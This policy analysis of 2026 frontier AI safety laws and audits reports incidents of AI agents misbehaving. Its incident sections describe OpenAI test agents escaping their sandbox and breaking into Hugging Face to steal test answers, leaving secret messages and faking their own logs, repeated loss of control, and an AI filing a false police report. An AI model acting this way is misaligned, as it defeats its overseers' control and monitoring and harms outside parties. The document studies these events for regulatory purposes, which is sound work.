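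The Midas Project, an outside group, tried to check whether Google was following its own framework. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the group asked whether Google had published any for this update.

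A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to release. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. This led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model.

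The evidence doesn't show whether Google tested Deep Think properly. Part of the jump in the score came from comparing a slow, careful mode with a standard model, so the jump doesn't prove that Google had changed the underlying model. Google says it ran extra tests, but outsiders had no published account of them for those seven days. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so whether Google had to publish one depends on which model people were using, which only Google knows.

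The dispute over xAI is simpler because the company had set a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger with models that work autonomously, as coding models often do.

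xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The company may have made the model more honest in order to meet its limit, in which case the threshold worked. It may also have trained the model to do well on this particular test, or simply been lucky. A single score just under the line can't separate these explanations, but a repeat with different questions could.

xAI made both releases under a framework written before SB 53 applied, so the first shows how much a voluntary promise constrained the company. If xAI did the same today under a framework covered by the law, it could face a penalty. It could avoid that penalty by replacing the 50% limit with a qualitative tier like those other companies use.

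### What the law adds for companies that publish little

Critics could catch xAI only because it had published a threshold, and they could question Google only because it had promised to test major updates. This is the best argument for disclosure laws. Without such laws, publication depends on a company's goodwill. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and still had none in June 2026.

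The law should matter most for developers that would otherwise publish little, but their record is mixed. Meta's new framework describes threats in more detail than its old one, and reviewers found that Meta was running more evaluations. But they also linked Meta's greater interest in severe risks to a change of leadership, so the law may not have caused these changes.

xAI is a harder test. Its August 2025 framework concerns weapons and cyberterrorist attacks that could kill more than 100 people, whereas California's law starts at 50. Reviewers also found that it named nobody with authority to make decisions, although SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance. If xAI was still relying on that document in 2026, an attorney general would have had a fairly strong case that it fell short. Such a case would have forced xAI to write more, and perhaps to appoint somebody to act on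 its test results.

Supporters of SB 53 also defend its lack of detailed standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good tests into law. Gallagher accepts this but objects to letting each company write its own standard. She prefers the model used in American accounting, where an expert body writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. This would give auditors something firmer to check than a company's own promises, but no such body exists for AI.

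### Other explanations for what changed

Even if safety practice clearly improved after January 2026, that would not show that SB 53 was the cause, because too much else changed in the same months. Models became far more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a later model within days of its release. Any developer would have tested models' hacking skills more carefully after these events, regardless of California's requirements.

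Competition, however, pushed developers to promise less. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, some of them arguing that competitors might not do the same. If SB 53 slowed this retreat without stopping it, a simple comparison of frameworks from before and after the law would miss its benefit. The European rules also make SB 53's effect harder to isolate, because OpenAI wrote one document for both regimes.

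OpenAI's largest changes came later in the year and seem to have had a different cause. In August it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This followed a security breach and signs that its Astra model was close to a critical level of hacking ability. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. For a company of OpenAI's size, that is far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

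OpenAI then made stronger promises. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring on site. These assessments are the most substantial new outside check at any of the five developers in 2026, and no state law required them.

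The index offers a rough comparison group for separating the law's effect from these other causes, because it also graded three Chinese companies, whose models probably fall below California's computing threshold. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, just before SB 53 took effect. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
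|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Average of these five | 1.87 | 1.78 | −0.08 |
| Average of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that American developers got slightly worse under the law. The difference-in-differences method used for the breach laws suggests that the law helped, because the Chinese companies' scores fell by 0.22 more. Neither result deserves much weight. The July edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, brought in a new reviewer, and graded many things that have nothing to do with testing. Chinese companies also face different regulators and pressures, so their scores are a poor guide to what Anthropic or Meta would have done without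 SB 53. With only five American companies, a single company can change the result a great deal. Leaving out xAI, which did not answer the survey this time, raises the apparent benefit from 0.22 to 0.33.

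## What the 2026 incidents showed about the laws

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. State officials said SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older, more general laws.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

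OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do significant damage by hacking. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

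OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the documents.

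If OpenAI's reading is right, whether its promise applied depends on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. SB 53 sets no standard for such proxy tests, so a developer can make a promise that applies only above some level of capability and then choose the test used to decide whether a model has reached it.

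OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute, because SB 53 would have let it add a few words about autonomy to its framework and publish the reason for the change. A lawyer who compared the framework with the release plans would probably have noticed the problem. Other developers now have a good reason to make that comparison before each release, but they also have a reason to put fewer checkable commitments in their frameworks. OpenAI's May compliance document leaves out the disputed safeguard, which is consistent with making fewer such commitments, although OpenAI also needed a new document for European regulators.

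The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Developers would have learned from a public decision whether a report on one model can settle what a whole framework means. When the office sued OpenAI nine months later, it centered the case on a different event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI said its models were responsible. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

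OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see their full ability. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets.

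A more thorough hacking test is also riskier, because it uses a stronger model with fewer safeguards, which does more damage if it gets out. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but it sets no standard for how securely the developer must run its tests. A law that only pushed companies to run more of these tests could have made such an accident more likely.

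### Why the state said no report was due

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of that office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under the law require harm that nobody has reported in this case.

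| Kind of incident | What the definition requires | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far smaller |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
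| Deception of the developer | Three conditions, all of which must hold | Debatable |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the three conditions for deception soon after the break-in:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
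- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a controlled setting and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

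KQED interprets the second condition differently and says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's interpretation, because it excludes only behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and OpenAI did not design this one to elicit deception.

The evidence of deception became stronger after they wrote. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a review which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This behaviour looks much more like deception than thoroughness. The case for a report therefore depends mainly on the third condition.

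Snow's conclusion is defensible, because five datasets are a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it is also reasonable to argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without their developer's knowledge shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Less than a month after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

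The New York and Illinois laws would have made no difference, because they define a critical safety incident the same way. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to events that a developer must report. New York may be able to close this gap without new legislation, since its AI office can add reporting requirements. In California, only the legislature can change the definition.

Legislators had known the threshold was high. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached it when SB 53 passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

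The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. They would want to know how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how well it had secured the test environment. The answers would show more about a developer's safety practice than most of what it must publish.

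METR and Redwood could answer only some of these questions because OpenAI set the terms of their review. It limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Calvin claims only that California could have been setting up mandatory audits by now. An auditor might have found a weakness in OpenAI's test environment before July, but nobody can check this. Wiener also had an interest in the answer, since he wrote both bills and was running for Congress.

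### A higher threshold than in the breach laws

The harm tests in many breach notification laws also let events go unreported. But even Alabama's lenient test requires a company to consider what might happen to the stolen data. By contrast, three of the four categories in the AI laws apply only after harm has occurred. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public would probably already know about the incident by then.

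California's breach law could have applied to the July break-in if the datasets contained unencrypted personal information. Hugging Face would then have had to notify people, because breach laws put that duty on the organisation that held the data. Neither kind of law clearly required OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, to tell anyone.

Two other 2026 incidents show how much depends on the definition. California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own internal systems. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups cite a news report that an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

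There are already proposals for a broader rule. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked the state on August 21 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or reveals a failure of safety or security.

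| Would the rule cover it? | Hugging Face break-in | Agents compromise only OpenAI's systems | False report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state definition | No, according to California | Only if it meets all three deception conditions | Only if it meets all three deception conditions |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes | No | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Yes | Yes | Probably |

OpenAI's wording covers little beyond the incident that had just embarrassed it. An attack that stays inside a developer's own network can be just as useful a warning, and outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

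A broad definition also has drawbacks. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report all of their cybersecurity incidents. Consumers may stop reading breach notices if they get too many, but AI incident reports go to officials whose job is to read them. Eighty reports a year from one company would be fewer than two a week. Officials could receive far more if developers had to report every minor event. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite press reports of companies investigating thousands of such events.

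California's first annual summary, due in January 2027, could list zero critical safety incidents for 2026 under the current definition. Researchers who studied the breach laws had the same problem with unreported breaches.

A duty to report what a company discovers can also discourage it from looking, as with the breach laws. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. Requiring developers to monitor their models, as OpenAI proposed, would help more with this problem than a shorter deadline.

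### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its precautions.

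The complaint's caption cites the Civil Code's public nuisance provision and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the introduction. It could still matter to the case, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The omission is interesting because one allegation closely resembles a breach of SB 53. The state says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. But those internal policies may not have been part of the framework, which covers only catastrophic risk. A claim that OpenAI misled its customers avoids both problems.

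The older laws also let the state ask for more than it could under SB 53. It is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices. An order to contain and monitor test models properly would change safety practice directly, whereas SB 53's main sanction is a penalty.

The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court that counted each misleading statement or misled customer as a violation could reach a much larger total.

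According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. Even so, the state learned the larger number by investigating, apparently not from the reporting system that SB 53 had set up.

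The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, and said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general.

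Pusateri has a point about other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and the advocacy groups' lawsuit, filed four days before the state's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. But other companies' incidents are not a defense against the state's main accusation, which is about how OpenAI monitored its tests and what it told people about them.

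The case somewhat resembles ChoicePoint's, in which federal regulators used an older law to punish a failure that California's breach law had exposed. SB 53 did less than the breach law, because Hugging Face and OpenAI made the July incident public themselves. The advocacy groups also had to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

### What changed, and when

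OpenAI made its largest changes after July. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, an end to live internet access during frontier training, and new requirements for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough). It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

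Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. If that assessment is right, none of the four incidents met the definition's deception test, and SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report them.

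| 2026 | Incident, publicity or official action | Change or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI notices irregular activity | None announced |
| July 16–21 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Coverage of the break-in continues | Anthropic begins disclosing its own incidents |
| August 10–21 | State hearing; OpenAI reports Astra's hacking ability during the month | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and asks for a stricter SB 53 |
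| August 26 | METR and Redwood publish their review around this time | OpenAI announces more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring |
| September | California announces its investigation | OpenAI proposes safety cases for training |
| September 20 – October 1 | A research model gains limited internet access; California serves its subpoena | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
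| November | California sues | OpenAI describes the end of live internet access and its safety case requirements |

The order of events suggests that incidents and publicity mattered more than enforcement, at least until the autumn. OpenAI's August pause and its first new safeguards came before California announced an investigation, so the investigation can't have prompted them unless OpenAI expected it. The September pause began after a new incident and about ten days before the subpoena. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, when California had not announced an investigation of either company.

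The dates are much weaker evidence about what caused the November changes. By then OpenAI had faced months of bad publicity, a subpoena and further incidents. It also had reason to protect its own systems, which its agents had compromised. Any of these could explain why it cut off live internet access, and companies often spend months carrying out a decision before announcing it.

The dates don't rule out an effect from SB 53 either. It had been in force for almost seven months when the break-in became public, so it didn't prevent the incident, but OpenAI might have monitored its tests even less without it. The prospect of stricter laws may also have encouraged both companies to act. The law covered every similar company, so there was none to compare them with.

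Security officers said of the breach laws that news of another company's breach helped them find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's disclosures may have helped other AI developers in the same way. A confidential report from OpenAI to the state would not have had that effect. If publicity did lead other developers to examine their tests, the state could make a broader reporting duty more useful by publishing some of what it learned.

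Some of these changes clearly affected practice. A company that stops training after an incident has let a bad result change a decision, which is one of the marks of better testing. The new test environments make testing safer but don't by themselves make it more thorough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the company was doing more than rewriting its policies.

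OpenAI had already paid those costs, so it had a commercial reason to want its competitors to face them too. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, telling Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb the cost of compliance. A year later it became the first major developer to ask for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, though the protections might also be necessary. Vogel and Kagan described the same pattern among manufacturers that had already met a strict standard. If the new duties applied only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the smallest start-ups would be largely unaffected, but a rival just above it would have to pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already built.

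## What experiments on paid auditors imply for the Illinois audit rule

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer will choose the auditor and pay the fee. A field experiment in India found that pollution auditors hired on those terms routinely reported dirty plants as clean, and that plants polluted less once someone else chose, paid and checked the auditors.

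### What the Illinois audit covers

The statute published by the Illinois General Assembly calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and reports. The auditor therefore has to check whether the developer:

- published a framework on all ten topics and followed it
- reviewed the framework yearly and justified any material changes
- put the required summaries in its transparency reports
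- sent the state its summaries of risk from internal use
- made false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance

The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections, although a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

None of these checks covers the quality of a test. If a framework promises an uplift trial, the auditor must find out whether the trial took place. The number of participants affects compliance only if the framework specified one.

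The auditor must also write a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define internal controls. A demanding auditor could ask who can stop a release and whether that person ever has, while a less demanding one could just describe the organisation chart.

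Illinois law seems to require more of a federal audit than of the state's own. A federal standard can replace the state's only if it requires audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". The clause that creates the state audit mentions only compliance, though an attorney general might cite the quoted phrase to argue that state auditors should examine the assessments themselves.

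Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The statute is a little looser. It requires competence to perform the audit, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by having hired a few.

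Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. The access clause doesn't mention interviews or access to the model, so an auditor can read the records of a biology test but has no clear right to question the testers or run the test again.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the law exempts unredacted copies held by state offices from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. Redactions can change a reader's conclusions, as METR found when it saw the examples Anthropic had withheld.

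A developer that fails to get an audit faces the law's main civil penalty, but the law sets no civil penalty for an auditor who signs an inaccurate report.

The first reports may also show little. The Illinois framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired early in 2028 would have only a short period to examine. The statute requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no date for finishing the work.

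### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best controlled evidence on such audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. The board certified the auditors and could order a plant to close. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

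The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers randomly picked 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They changed the audits in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
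- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down numbers that would pass.

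Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the old audits probably did not fail because the auditors lacked skill.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. The researchers measured the emissions themselves, so more careful paperwork could not have produced the result. Stricter checks made the plants' reports accurate, and the plants changed their conduct as a result, which is the effect supporters of AI audits hope for.

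Every plant in the experiment had one of two kinds of audit, so the results can't show that an audit under the old system was worse than no audit. The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so the results show their combined effect but not how much each one contributed.

### How much of the experiment Illinois adopted

| Feature | New system in Gujarat | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
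| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | Missing: the developer chooses |
| Source of the fee | Central pool | Missing: the developer pays |
| Size of the fee | Fixed in advance | Partly present: negotiable, but cannot depend on the findings |
| Repeat checks | Independent staff repeat a random sample | Missing |
| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Missing |
| Standard | The state's pollution limits | Missing: mostly the developer's own framework |
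| What the regulator sees | The auditor's readings | Partly present: a redacted report |

The rule that payment can't depend on the findings protects this year's fee but not next year's contract. An auditor deciding whether to report a skipped test would weigh two amounts:

*cost of a critical report = chance that the client leaves × profit the auditor would lose*

*cost of a lenient report = chance that somebody exposes it × what the auditor would then lose*

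Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client is worth $5 million in future profit and has a 40% chance of leaving after a critical report. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $20 million in other business. The expected cost is then $2 million for the critical report and $1 million for the lenient one, so the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. If the state assigned auditors, the client could not leave, and the critical report would no longer carry that $2 million cost. If the state instead rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $4 million. Illinois made neither change, though either would remove the financial reason for leniency in this example.

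Auditors of AI developers may still behave better than those in Gujarat. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, so an employee who knows that a test never happened may be able to see what the auditor wrote about it. The law protects safety staff who then tell the attorney general. A large audit firm also has a reputation to protect. But there are so few large frontier developers that an auditor who loses one client may lose much of the market.

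Illinois could copy more of the experiment with few administrative changes. Its agency already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and legislators could let it collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors. Random assignment would mean less with five or ten companies than with hundreds of plants, but it is more important that developers not choose their own auditors.

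Repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI audits, because repeating an uplift trial takes months and new participants, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney a day later. A state expert could more easily rescore the answers from a sample of tests or compare the testers' logs with the published summary. If the expert checked one finding in five, an auditor with a single false finding would go undetected 80% of the time, but one with five would do so only about a third of the time.

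### Certified companies that hackers breached

A closer parallel in data security is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies such as Visa and Mastercard created for businesses that handle card data. Large retailers and payment processors must have a yearly assessment. As in Illinois, they choose and pay the assessor, but the assessor works from a detailed list of controls that somebody else wrote. A council that the card companies set up approves the assessors and can withdraw approval for poor work.

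Hackers have breached companies that passed security assessments. An assessor found the processor Heartland Payment Systems compliant in April 2008, and thieves later took data on about 130 million cards. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said afterwards that the assessments had been of no value. Target said it was certified in September 2013, about two months before a breach exposed some 40 million cards.

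Visa said in 2009 that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach. This supports the standard but casts doubt on the assessments, since it implies that companies either lapsed soon after passing or should never have passed. The claim is also a little circular, because investigators search for lapses after a breach and, with so many controls to check, will usually find one.

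The assessments in these cases may still have prevented some breaches at certified companies, but nobody ran an experiment like Gujarat's to find out. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission was concerned enough to order nine assessors to explain how they worked, including how often they gave a client a failing assessment and whether they also sold clients other services.

Timing could be an even bigger problem for AI audits. A developer may release several models between yearly audits and face pressure to meet a deadline for each. An auditor who confirms that the company tested its January model properly has learned little about the one it will release in September.

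### Auditing a promise the developer wrote

Assessors at Target had an outside standard, but an Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework. A company that promises "appropriate evaluations" can therefore pass with modest ones. A clean report might then do some harm, because customers could read it as a judgement that the model is safe. Gallagher raised a similar objection to Anthropic's compliance framework.

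Supporters can reply that an auditor sees things no outsider sees now. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, and the Illinois audit supplies one. The audit also makes false statements riskier, because a company that tells the public it ran a test must expect the auditor to ask for the records. The executive who signs off on that statement therefore has a reason to ask for the records before signing.

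In the earlier example, skipping the outside trial saved the company $3 million but risked a $1 million fine and $20 million of damage to its reputation. Skipping it therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes 3/21, or about 14%. Even a mediocre auditor should notice a missing trial more often than that, but the auditor must also be willing to report it.

Without the reputational damage, though, it would not be worth spending $3 million on the trial to avoid a $1 million fine, even if the audit were perfect. The audit report therefore has to reach people whose opinion the company cares about, in a form they can understand. A heavily redacted copy and a "high-level summary" written by the developer may not do that.

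The two positions are compatible. An audit should make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them another reason to promise less. It would improve testing most at a company that has a precise framework but follows it poorly, and least at one that wrote a vague framework on purpose. Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum tests. An outside standard would also help, because the auditor could check the company against more than its own text.

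### Who could do the audits

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but people are still writing them for frontier AI.

The most developed attempt to define a frontier AI audit comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) defines it as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The Illinois audit covers much of the verification but little of the evaluation.

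The paper also proposes four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves, ranging from time-limited checks of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An Illinois report would be much more informative if it included its assurance level than if it included only a finding that the developer had "substantially complied". Contributors came from at least 28 organisations, including Yale University and the safety certification company UL Solutions, but the paper notes that being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim. No profession has adopted the proposal as a standard.

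Qualified auditors are scarce. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes finding enough of them as one of the main obstacles to AVERI's plan. AI developers want to hire the same experts and can usually pay more. When California considered an audit requirement for SB 53, it planned to wait until 2030 so that there was time for growth in what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors". Illinois has allowed two years less for that growth.

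The number of audits will be small, probably fewer than a dozen a year, so finding auditors who are both expert and independent may be harder than finding enough staff. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models already work with the developers. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer without saying whether fees for other work count. If they do, some of the best-qualified organisations may have to choose between testing a company's models and auditing it.

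California is trying to build a profession of AI evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). According to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the standards law, its framework is voluntary, takes effect on January 1, and requires these organisations to have appropriate expertise. Johnson also reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluators.

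Illinois will create demand for auditors from 2028, and California will have a list of auditors and some rules for their conduct. An Illinois developer that hired a firm outside the Californian scheme might have to explain why. Neither law would have had that effect alone, so this is one of the few areas where a second state's mandate could improve the quality of checking as well as increasing paperwork.

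### California's bill for evaluators inside companies

California may soon go further than Illinois. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7 (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026, California State Assembly website). The bill would put "state-assigned embedded evaluators" in large frontier developers and require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.

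| | Illinois law | California's AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force for audits from 2028 | Introduced in December 2026 |
| Who selects the outsider | The developer | The state |
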